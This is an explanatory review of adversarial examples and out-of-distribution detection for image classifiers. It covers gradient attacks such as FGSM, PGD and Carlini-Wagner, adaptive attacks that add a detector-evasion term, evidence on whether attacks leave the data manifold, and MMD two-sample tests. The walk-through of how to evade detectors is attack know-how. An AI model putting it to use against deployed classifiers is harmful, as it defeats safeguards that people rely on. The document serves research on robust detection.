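# Are adversarial examples out-of-distribution inputs, and can one detector catch both?

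## What are adversarial examples, out-of-distribution inputs and detectors?

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures to sort new ones into a fixed list of categories. Its accuracy on a test set is good evidence of how it will do on similar pictures but weak evidence of how it will do on others, so its users want a warning when an input is unlike the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different source than the training data, such as a photograph of a bicycle given to a classifier trained only on animals. Researchers have built many detectors that flag such inputs. An adversarial example is a picture that looks ordinary but that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. If adversarial examples are also OOD, one detector could catch both. Whether they are, and whether one detector is enough, depends largely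 on how the terms are defined and on how much the person who makes the adversarial example knows about the detector.

### Confidence and features

The classifiers here are neural networks, which pass an image's pixel values through a series of layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. A detector can read these numbers at several points. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) sorts detectors by whether they use the network's features (the outputs of the layers before the last), its logits (the raw outputs of the last layer, one per class) or its probabilities (the logits after normalisation).

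The normalisation function, called softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and truck produces the logits 5, 2 and 1. Softmax turns them into 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network's label is "cat", and its softmax confidence, the largest probability, is 0.936.

"Confidence" is a slightly misleading word here, because softmax divides all the probability among the listed classes and leaves none for "none of these". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. Unless something rejects the selfies, the classifier labels each one as a dish, perhaps with high confidence.

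### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019). A network called GoogLeNet labelled the original correctly but labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with high confidence. The alteration was so faint that the illustration shows an amplified version of it.

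*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that is close to a natural input x but that the classifier labels differently. A natural input is one that nobody has tampered with. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as "gibbon".

*Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) writes an adversarial example as x′ = x + δ, where x is the original input and the size of the perturbation δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Two measures of size are common. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

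The choice of distance affects which changes an attacker can make. CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 numbers per image. A common L∞ budget is 8/255, which lets every number move by about 3% of its range. If every number moves by that much, the L2 distance is about 1.74 on a scale where each number runs from 0 to 1. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 instead gives a distance of 1 under both measures. An L∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows only the first change, and an L2 budget of 1 allows only the second. A claim that a classifier or detector withstands attack applies only to a particular distance and ε.

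Attackers find the perturbation with the same calculus that trained the network. Training computes a loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong, and works out for every weight in the network which direction of change would lower it. The list of these directions is the gradient. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels so that the loss goes up. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

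x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, y is the correct label, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε. Each change is tiny, but they all push the model towards error. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack researchers use most, starts at a random point within the budget and takes many smaller steps along the sign of the gradient, pulling the image back whenever a step takes it outside the budget.

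Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the nearest image that gets the wrong label, with no fixed limit on the distance. It minimises the squared L2 distance plus a penalty that shrinks as the logit of the target class rises relative to the others. The parameter κ sets how far the target's logit must lead before the penalty stops falling. With κ at zero, the target's logit ends up only just ahead, while a large κ produces an adversarial example that the network misclassifies with high confidence, so the attacker partly controls the softmax confidence.

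All of this assumes access to the network's weights. Attackers without that access can estimate gradients by querying the network, typically fewer than 1,000 times according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). They can also build adversarial examples on a substitute network, and these often fool the real one too.

### New classes and unfamiliar styles

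The phrase "a different source" covers two situations that call for different responses. In *semantic shift*, the categories change, while in *covariate shift*, the categories stay the same but something else about the images changes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the examples of a system that meets a bicycle when it has no bicycle category, and a system that has to work at night, where everything in view may be familiar but performance is likely to drop. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines semantic shift more formally as new images belonging to none of the training classes, and covariate shift as a difference in the distribution of images P(x) between training and use while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same.

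New classes can also be more or less distant from the training data. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) explains that near-OOD images differ from the training data mainly in category, while far-OOD images also differ in general appearance. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, photographs of other objects and animals from the related CIFAR-100 dataset are near-OOD, and cropped pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset are far-OOD.

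Yang and colleagues list adversarial examples under covariate shift, next to changes of style. Karunanayake and colleagues also place them there, as the kind of covariate shift closest to the training data. Under this classification, adversarial examples are out-of-distribution.

Adversarial examples count as OOD only in a weak sense, though. Most work on OOD detection looks for new classes, as Yang and colleagues point out, because under covariate shift engineers usually want the classifier to still give the right answer. A perturbed image of a panda still has a correct label, unlike a selfie given to a food classifier. But a hospital, for example, may well want a diagnostic system to refuse any scan that departs from its training data, whatever the reason.

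The definitions also differ in that an image is adversarial only if it fools a particular classifier, whereas whether it is out-of-distribution depends on the training data, not on any classifier's mistakes. The same altered image may fool one network and be harmless to another. Adversarial examples could still be out-of-distribution in practice, for instance if perturbations push images off the data manifold, the thin surface near which natural images are supposed to lie, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

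### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. In the usual OOD convention, a high score means the input is "familiar", and the detector flags everything below the threshold. The oldest such score is softmax confidence. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector passes the cat picture above, which scores 0.936, and flags a selfie that the food classifier labels "dumpling" with confidence 0.4. Other scores use the image's features, for example by measuring how far they are from those of the training images.

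An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to flag inputs unlike the training data. An adversarial-example detector is meant to flag perturbed inputs, and is sometimes a second network trained for that purpose. A joint detector is meant to flag both. All three use scores and thresholds in the same way.

The true positive rate is the share of bad inputs (attacked or out-of-distribution) that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. Setting the threshold to flag more inputs tends to raise both rates, and a detector that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate but a false positive rate of 100%. Many OOD papers, including the survey by Karunanayake and colleagues, instead count clean inputs as the positives, so their "FPR95" is the share of bad inputs that the detector misses when the threshold lets 95% of clean inputs pass.

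The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes this trade-off in one number. The AUROC equals the chance that the detector ranks a random bad input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Suppose three clean images have suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two attacked images have scores of 0.3 and 0.9. The attacked image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank clean inputs as more suspicious than bad ones.

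A detector can catch many out-of-distribution inputs and miss almost all adversarial examples. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested low softmax confidence as a detector on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. It separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 0.89 and from CIFAR-100 images with 0.85. Against PGD attacks, its AUROC was 0.37 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.02 at 8/255, because the attack makes the network more confident in the wrong class than it normally is in the right one.

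A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless, because AUROC does not account for how rare bad inputs are. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 images are adversarial examples, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of clean images. It flags about 9.5 adversarial images and 500 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged images are adversarial. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises that share to about 9%, and cutting it to 0.1% raises it to roughly half.

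Whether this is tolerable depends on what happens after each flag. Five hundred extra checks may be acceptable to a bank but are out of the question for a car that would have to brake each time. NIST describes similar proportions in a commercial phishing detector that passes uncertain web pages to security analysts. Among 4,600 of these pages, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, a little over 2%. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, and apparently no gradient-based methods. The proportion also depends on how often attackers choose to attack, unlike the prevalence of a disease, which is roughly a fact of nature.

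### Fixed and adaptive attacks

According to Carlini and Wagner (2017), researchers turned to detection because attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed and detecting them seemed easier. NIST now considers detection just as difficult. Testing a detector requires deciding what the attacker knows. A fixed attack targets only the classifier, because the attacker doesn't know about the detector or ignores it. An adaptive attack targets the classifier and detector together. Carlini and Wagner also consider an attacker who knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but not its final parameters, and who therefore develops the attack on a copy they train themselves.

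Much of the disagreement about whether detectors catch adversarial examples comes from this distinction, because a detector can do very well against a fixed attack and fail badly against an adaptive one. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tells researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and to attack the whole defence end to end. Real attackers often know less, but a detector that depends on secrecy stops working when the secret gets out. NIST also notes that the field has a long history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed stronger ones.

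An adaptive attack can be simple. The attacker keeps the same gradient method but adds a term for the detector's score to the quantity being optimised, with a weight λ that sets how much evading the detector matters compared with fooling the classifier. Kalita and Singh tried this on their own detector, which makes six mild changes to each image (a slight rotation, some blur, JPEG compression and so on) and checks whether the network's label and confidence stay stable. Adversarial examples tend to be unstable under such changes. The table gives their results for four of the networks.

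| Weight on evasion (λ) | Labels changed, ε = 4/255 | Detector's AUROC, ε = 4/255 | Labels changed, ε = 8/255 | Detector's AUROC, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed attack) | 98% | 0.81 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

The bottom row is the least worrying of the three, even though the detector does far worse than guessing there. More than nine in ten attacks fail to change the label, and an unflagged image that keeps its original label does no harm. The middle row is worse for the defender because most attacks succeed and the detector is mediocre. Kalita and Singh tried only one adaptive objective, with 20 steps, and don't claim that the detector is robust, so the trade-off in the table may well disappear under a better attack.

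An attacker can also target the novelty detector directly. For example, if a food classifier's detector would normally reject a selfie, the attacker can compute the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the pixels and perturb the selfie until the score rises above the threshold. Lowering the score in the same way makes the detector reject an ordinary photograph of soup. Karunanayake and colleagues call resistance to these attacks *robust OOD detection*, and distinguish it from the task of a joint detector, which must detect clean novel images and perturbed familiar ones.

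## Do adversarial examples come from a different distribution than natural images?

Adversarial examples could differ in distribution from natural images in two ways. A set of attacked images may contain some kinds of picture far more often than a natural set does, or each attacked image may be improbable by itself because natural sources almost never produce anything like it. An attack can change how common each kind of picture is without producing a single improbable image. A detector that examines one image at a time can respond only to something unusual in that image, whereas a two-sample test compares a whole batch with a batch of clean images.

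### An interval and a line

An attack with budget ε moves each input by at most ε, so the attacked distribution is within ε of the original in Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance we have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. However small ε is, the total variation distance between the two can still be as large as 1. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

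Suppose inputs are single numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier errs only between 0.50 and 0.51, so it gets 1% of clean inputs wrong. An attacker who can change each input by up to ε = 0.1 can push any number between 0.40 and 0.61 into that interval, which raises the error rate to 21%. The average input moves by only 0.01, but the total variation distance between the clean and attacked distributions is 0.20. In a batch of 100 attacked inputs, about 21 would fall in the interval, compared with about one in a clean batch.

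Each attacked number, however, was as probable as any other before the attack, so nobody who sees 0.505 alone can tell whether an attacker put it there. A defender who knew where the faulty interval was could flag everything inside it, at a false positive rate of 1%, but could also just correct the labels there and not need a detector.

Suppose inputs are points (x, y) in a plane, and all natural data lie on the line y = 0, with x between 0 and 1. Points with x below 0.5 belong to class A and the rest to class B. The classifier computes x + 20y and answers B if the result is at least 0.5. It classifies every natural point correctly because y is always 0. An attacker who starts at (0.2, 0) would have to move 0.3 along the line to reach class B, and the point would then really belong to B. Moving up by 0.015 raises the sum by the same amount. The resulting point, (0.2, 0.015), fools the classifier,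 but it is off the line and so never occurs in the natural data.

A budget of 0.03 is enough to flip every label in this example. The attacked points don't overlap with the natural ones, so the total variation distance is 1, and a detector that flags any nonzero y catches every attack with no false positives. If real images are like this, a good enough novelty detector should catch individual adversarial examples, but it can't if they are like the interval example.

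### Evidence that attacks leave the data manifold

The idea that adversarial examples are improbable dates back to the first work on them in deep networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who reported them in 2013, attributed them to "rare pockets" of the classifier's surface, according to *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018). *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) credits Szegedy's paper with the off-manifold hypothesis, which says that adversarial examples lie close to clean data but off the data manifold. These claims differ slightly, since a rare pocket could also lie on the manifold.

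In *PixelDefend*, Song et al. (2017) tested whether attacked images are improbable. They used a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities to get the probability of the whole image. They trained it only on clean CIFAR-10 images, so it had no information about the attacks or about the classifier, a network with 92% accuracy on clean test images.

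They then ranked each new image by probability among the training images. If T of the N training images are no more probable than the new one, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an image with T = 499 gets a p-value of about 0.01. The p-values of clean test images should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they almost were. Images attacked with a budget of 8/255 typically had probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones, and their p-values were far from evenly spread. The deviation was largest for gradient-sign attacks and smaller, though still clear, for attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's that minimize the change to the image.

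Song and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because of covariate shift, much as a network trained on handwritten digits would fail on photographs of house numbers. Their control experiment makes this doubtful. Random noise of the same maximum size also made images improbable but reduced the classifier's accuracy far less. An improbable image is therefore not necessarily adversarial, and a detector that flags improbable images will also flag harmless noisy ones. The attacks were also fixed, not adapted to evade a detector. Against one density detector, attackers have produced adversarial images, most of which the detector scored as more natural than the originals.

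Stutz and colleagues asked which way attacks move an image. They built FONTS, a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because a program generates the images, the manifold is known exactly. They attacked the classifier with PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.3, almost ten times what is usual for CIFAR-10. For each attacked image, they then searched for the nearest clean image of the same letter in the same typeface, varying only the transformation.

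The nearest clean letter was almost always the original image, so the distance from the attacked image to the manifold was about the same as the length of the perturbation, as happens when the perturbation leaves the manifold at a right angle. At 45 degrees, another clean letter would have been nearer, at about 71% of the perturbation's length. Stutz and colleagues found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, by approximating the manifold around each image with a flat patch through its 50 nearest neighbours. Some background pixels in EMNIST never change, so any attack that alters them produces an image with zero probability.

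These right angles are less remarkable than they sound, because almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, as Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) point out in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. If images have n pixel values and the manifold has k dimensions, a random perturbation is about √(n/k) times as long as its component along the manifold. A FONTS image has 784 pixel values, but only a handful of transformation settings can vary once the letter and typeface are fixed, so a random perturbation would also leave that manifold at close to a right angle.

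### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues also tried to explain why attacks leave the manifold. In their model, the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one class to the other, lies almost flat against the image manifold. Early in training, the boundary moves close to the whole manifold. It then develops shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above the images of the other. An attacker only has to push an image a short way through the nearby boundary, roughly at right angles to the manifold. In the usual picture, by contrast, the boundary is a wall between two clusters of images, and the attacker pushes an image towards the other cluster.

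Natural images of cats and guacamole may all lie on a thin manifold, with huge regions on either side containing images that look like neither but that the network classifies as one or the other. This would explain why adversarial perturbations are so small, and why the change that turns a cat into guacamole for the network doesn't look like guacamole. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes this idea measurable. It defines a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as all the inputs to which the network gives that class with a probability above a threshold such as 0.9, and aims to relate the dimension of this set to robust accuracy.

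Shamir and colleagues observed the two phases directly on toy data in two and three dimensions, but had only indirect evidence for real images. When they trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the decision boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated without falling further, as their model predicts.

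To find directions along the manifold, they approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. Slightly changing each number in the code gives a set of directions along the manifold near that image. They then ran PGD attacks with L2 budgets and split each perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part off it. They also ran attacks that could move only along the manifold or only off it.

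| Dataset | Pixel values (n) | Manifold dimensions (k) | Perturbation length ÷ its on-manifold part | Same ratio for random noise | Share of the effect due to the on-manifold part | Distance needed on the manifold, relative to a free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 16 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 8% | 3.6× |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4% | 6.2× |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 2% | 5.7× |

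The on-manifold part of ordinary attacks contributed almost nothing to changing the label. Attacks that could move the input only off the manifold had to move it just 1% to 3% farther than unrestricted attacks did.

But the comparison with random noise suggests that attacks leave the manifold largely because nearly all directions lead off it, not because the network is especially weak in those directions. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the perturbations were more perpendicular to the manifold than random noise would be. If the network is almost linear near an image, as Shamir and colleagues treat it, restricting an attack to a random set of k directions would multiply the distance it needs by about √(n/k), or 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 for the three datasets. Restricting it to the manifold multiplied the distance by 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7, so the directions along the manifold are roughly as useful to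 an attacker as any others, and more useful on MNIST.

The autoencoder is also a crude approximation of the manifold. Shamir and colleagues trained it on only two classes each from CIFAR-10 (planes and cars) and ImageNet (goldfish and white sharks). They report an average L2 distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, while the perturbations that fooled the network had a length of about 0.3. Their mean squared error implies a smaller distance of about 0.55. Either way, the reconstruction error is larger than the perturbation, so the autoencoder can indicate which directions are natural but can't establish whether a particular attacked image is on the manifold.

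More recent evidence supports the same conclusion for CLIP, a different kind of model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. *GeoDetect* (2026) measures CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet-V2 images and shows that attacks shift them into directions that clean images rarely use.

### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also built attacks that stay on the manifold, so an attacker does not have to leave it. They used generative models with an encoder, which turns an image into a short code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. The attack looks for a small change to the code, rather than to the pixels, that makes the classifier mislabel the decoded image. They trained a separate generative model for each class so that an altered "5" would still be a "5".

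The resulting changes look meaningful. The attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8 and the collar of a pullover, whereas ordinary attacks add something like random noise. These adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. Stutz and colleagues consider them generalisation errors, the same sort of mistake that a classifier makes on ordinary test images, but found by deliberate search. Training on them also improved accuracy on clean test images. As in the interval example, the attacker finds natural-looking inputs that the classifier already got wrong and makes them common.

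Xiao and colleagues made the strongest claim for on-manifold attacks, that they succeed more often than off-manifold attacks on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Their generative attack runs PGD on the latent code of a generative model. Adversarial training means training a network on images perturbed by PGD. The table shows the share of images that the classifier still labelled correctly.

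| Dataset | Ordinary network, PGD on pixels | Ordinary network, generative attack | Adversarially trained network, PGD on pixels | Adversarially trained network, generative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.9% | 10.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 3.4% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.0% | 0.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

For ordinary networks, the claim holds only on CIFAR-10, and by a small margin. The results are much more striking for adversarially trained networks, which withstood many pixel attacks but failed under generative ones. Conversely, networks trained on generative attacks kept only 2.1% accuracy on MNIST and 3.2% on CIFAR-10 under PGD pixel attacks. Training on both kinds of attack kept accuracy above 95% against either one on MNIST, but left only 28.5% against the generative attack on CIFAR-10.

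However, the generative attack limits the change to the code, and a small change to the code can change the pixels a lot. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting images aren't close to the originals. The classifier may well be wrong about most of these images, but they aren't adversarial examples in the sense of small perturbations. How often the attack succeeds also depends on how large a change to the code the experimenter allows.

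Xiao and colleagues tested this with attacks that had a fixed L2 budget. For each class of CIFAR-10 training images, they ordered the 3,072 possible directions by how much the images vary along them. The directions with the most variation approximate the manifold, and those with the least approximate the space off it. With a budget of 0.5, attacking an ordinary network along the top 500 directions reduced its accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% along the bottom 500 and 5.27% when the attack could use all directions. On an adversarially trained network, attacks along the top and bottom 1,000 directions left accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43%, but the paper contradicts itself about which figure belongs to which attack.

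### How much depends on the approximation

Shamir and colleagues found that on-manifold attacks are weak, while Xiao and colleagues found that they are strong. Much of this conflict comes from what each group used as the manifold. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues compared 128 natural directions with the 2,944 remaining ones, so off-manifold attacks had 23 times as many directions to choose from. Xiao and colleagues compared 500 directions with another 500. Natural directions could be somewhat more useful to an attacker on average, while nearly all of the useful directions are still off the manifold.

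The distance an attack needs also depends on how many directions it can use. If all directions were equally useful, an attack along 500 directions would need about half the distance of one along 128. As the number of allowed directions approaches 3,072, the restricted attack becomes the ordinary one, and calling it "on-manifold" no longer means much. The top 500 directions span a flat space, and an arbitrary combination of them need not look like a real photograph, so some of the attacked images that Xiao and colleagues count as on-manifold may lie off the manifold.

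Xiao and colleagues' own theory supports the view that ordinary attacks go off the manifold. They analysed data from a mixture of Gaussians that lie in a flat space with fewer dimensions than the inputs. In this setting, an ordinary attack makes the loss infinite because any step out of the flat space reaches a point with zero probability, as in the line example. An on-manifold attack raises the loss by a finite amount that grows with the dimension of the flat space. So the two groups agree that ordinary attacks leave the manifold and that on-manifold adversarial examples exist. They disagree on how easily an attacker can find on-manifold examples within a small pixel budget, and neither group's approximation is good enough to settle this for photographs.

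Artificial images make it possible to avoid the approximation. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) generated pictures of curves and trained a classifier to tell whether each curve crosses itself. A program computes both the picture and its correct label from a list of numbers, so one can attack those numbers and then recompute the true label. Their 34-layer network, trained on 66 million pictures, about 55 times as many as in ImageNet, reached 98.75% accuracy on new pictures.

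The strongest on-manifold attack reduced accuracy to 94.8%. A pixel attack with an L2 budget of 0.15, which allows only changes that are very hard to see, reduced it to 12.86%. The on-manifold errors were closer to the true class boundary than typical pictures, and many looked ambiguous to people. Pixel attacks succeeded just as easily on pictures with an obvious crossing. For a classifier with this much clean data, on-manifold attacks find only a limited number of hard cases.

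Kindermans and Staats then trained a network on pictures with random noise added to every pixel. The noise thickens the manifold, so pictures with small adversarial perturbations now fall inside it. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, which means about 92% of the errors disappeared. This is good evidence that leaving the manifold caused most of the errors here, and it is more direct than measuring angles.

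It also shows how the line example can become the interval example. After noise training, PGD was still much more effective than random noise of the same length, even though Kindermans and Staats note that both kinds of perturbed picture were equally likely under the new training distribution. The attacker was finding rare mistakes among ordinary inputs, and no measure of probability would distinguish them.

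These results probably don't transfer fully to photographs. With 32,758 training pictures instead of 66 million, clean accuracy was only 89.35%. Doubling the pictures' height and width weakened the on-manifold attack further, leaving accuracy at 98.62%. But it also made noise training less effective against a pixel attack of the same strength per pixel, under which accuracy was 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats expect noise training to work less well as images grow, because the volume around the manifold grows so quickly.

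Attackers can also have reasons other than evading detectors to stay near the manifold, such as making their attacks work on other networks. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that ordinary attacks often fail on other networks because they drift off the manifold into regions peculiar to the network they were computed on. Its method suppresses the off-manifold part of the perturbation during the attack, with operations as simple as resizing the image or reducing the number of colour levels, while keeping to the same perturbation budget. If such methods spread, adversarial examples may become less conspicuous even when attackers aren't trying to evade a detector.

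### Should a detector flag them?

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, treat adversarial examples as a special type of out-of-distribution input. They argue that a perturbation will probably move an image off the manifold of natural images, where the classifier has no training data, so a model that reports high uncertainty in such regions will detect the attack. They train prior networks to do this. They accept that some adversarial examples lie on the manifold, but think nobody can avoid these entirely because they are part of the classifier's ordinary error rate.

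The evidence supports the first step of this argument for ordinary attacks. The step from "off the manifold" to "should be flagged" is weaker. Random noise also takes images off the manifold, and a different lens or JPEG compression might too, as Kindermans and Staats note. A detector that flags everything off the manifold will reject many images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. It will also miss many out-of-distribution inputs, because Malinin and Gales place every natural image on the manifold, including images of classes that the classifier has never seen. For example, a photograph of a bicycle is out-of-distribution for an animal classifier but still on the manifold. A detector for both would have to recognise adversarial images that lie off the manifold and natural images of unfamiliar classes that lie on it.

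Kindermans and Staats say that adversarial examples clearly come from a different distribution, since classifiers make so many more errors on them, but that the term "out-of-distribution" applies poorly to individual images. They prefer to ask whether an image is on the manifold. The interval example supports their objection, since you can't tell from the number 0.505 alone which distribution it came from. But the objection doesn't apply to every image. In the line example, a single point off the line can't have come from the natural source, and a selfie given to a food classifier is nearly as clear a case. Kindermans and Staats also admit that it is extremely hard to decide whether a given photograph is on the manifold.

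Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, take the opposite view to Malinin and Gales. They consider perturbations that leave an image's meaning unchanged, and stipulate that these never move an image into or out of the distribution. For example, a slightly perturbed photograph of a cat is still in-distribution for a cat classifier, and a slightly perturbed selfie is still out-of-distribution for a food classifier. The detector should therefore ignore the perturbation.

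Chen and colleagues ran a fixed PGD attack, with an L∞ budget of 1/255 and ten steps, on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They fed the attacked images to nine out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, with each threshold set to reject 5% of clean images. The detectors flagged between 4.02% and 12.95% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10, and between 0.06% and 8.08% on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues took these results as evidence that adversarial examples with small perturbations are closer to in-distribution than to OOD images.

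The experiment shows that these detectors rarely notice such attacks, but not whether attacked images come from a different distribution. Most of the nine detectors rely on the classifier's softmax output, which PGD inflates, as Kalita and Singh's results showed. Plain softmax confidence flagged only 0.06% of attacked CIFAR-100 images, compared with 5% of clean ones. PixelCNN, which had no connection to the classifier, gave attacked images much lower probabilities. That was at a budget of 8/255, though, and 1/255 is the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store, so the two experiments don't directly contradict each other.

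Chen and colleagues' definition doesn't really depend on the experiment, because it describes what a detector ought to do. A good practical argument for it is that a perturbed stop sign, like the altered panda, still has a correct label, and a car that uses this label does better than one that refuses to answer. Recent work on robust OOD detection has largely adopted this convention. *HALO* (2025) and *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* both count an attack as successful when the detector rejects a perturbed familiar image. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier detectors for raising needless alarms by treating perturbed familiar images as out-of-distribution.

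The convention works less well when the classifier would mislabel the image. If the detector rejects a perturbed stop sign that the classifier would have labeled "speed limit", the detector has failed under the definition in *HALO*. Malinin and Gales count an attack as successful only if it both changes the label and escapes detection, so by their measure the detector has succeeded. Their measure seems better here, because a refusal is usually less harmful than a confident mistake, though a correct label would be better than either.

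A detector that rejects attacked images discards more correct answers when the classifier is more accurate under attack. In Xiao and colleagues' table, the ordinary network labelled about 5 of 100 CIFAR-10 images correctly under the PGD attack, so a detector that rejected all 100 would prevent about 95 errors and lose about 5 correct answers. The adversarially trained network labelled about 50 correctly, so the same detector would prevent about 50 errors and lose about 50 correct answers.

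## Can a statistical test tell a batch of adversarial images from a batch of clean ones?

A batch of images can reveal an attack even if no single image looks unusual, as in the interval example. A two-sample test assesses whether a batch of new images and a reference batch of clean ones could plausibly have come from the same source.

### How a two-sample test works

The test starts by assuming the null hypothesis, that both batches come from the same distribution. It computes a statistic, a number that tends to be larger the more the batches differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is at or below a threshold α, usually 0.05, the test rejects the null hypothesis and raises an alarm.

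A test's false alarm rate is the share of clean batches it flags, and its power is the share of attacked batches it flags. These correspond to a detector's false positive and true positive rates, but they are computed over batches instead of images. A valid test has a false alarm rate of at most α, the chosen significance level. A p-value above α doesn't show that the batches come from the same distribution, because a weak test or a small batch can miss a real difference.

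The usual statistic in this work is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It depends on a kernel, a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two inputs are. The squared MMD between two distributions P and Q is

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E means the average. The formula adds the average similarity within P to the average similarity within Q, then subtracts twice the average similarity between P and Q. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

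Suppose batch X contains the numbers −1 and 1, and batch Y contains −3 and 3. The squared MMD is the average kernel value over pairs within X, plus the average within Y, minus twice the average across the batches. Pairs within a batch include each number paired with itself. With the kernel k(a, b) = ab, the pairs within X give 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average 0. The other two averages are also 0, so the squared MMD is 0 even though the batches have no number in common. With the kernel (1 + ab)², the averages are 2 within X, 82 within Y and 10 across, so the squared MMD is 2 + 82 − 2 × 10 = 64.

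The kernel ab compares only the means of the batches, which are both 0, so it can't tell the batches apart. The kernel (1 + ab)² expands to 1 + 2ab + a²b², and the a²b² term also compares the averages of the squares, which are 1 and 9. The choice of kernel therefore determines which differences a test can detect.

Most tests on images use a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/h²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In theory, the MMD with this kernel is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In practice, its value depends heavily on the bandwidth h, which sets how quickly the similarity falls. For the four numbers above, the squared MMD is about 0.30 with h = 4 but only about 0.000002 with h = 100, because every number then looks almost identical to every other. If h is tiny, every number resembles only itself, and any two batches of two numbers,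 all four distinct, have a squared MMD of 1, whether or not they come from the same source.

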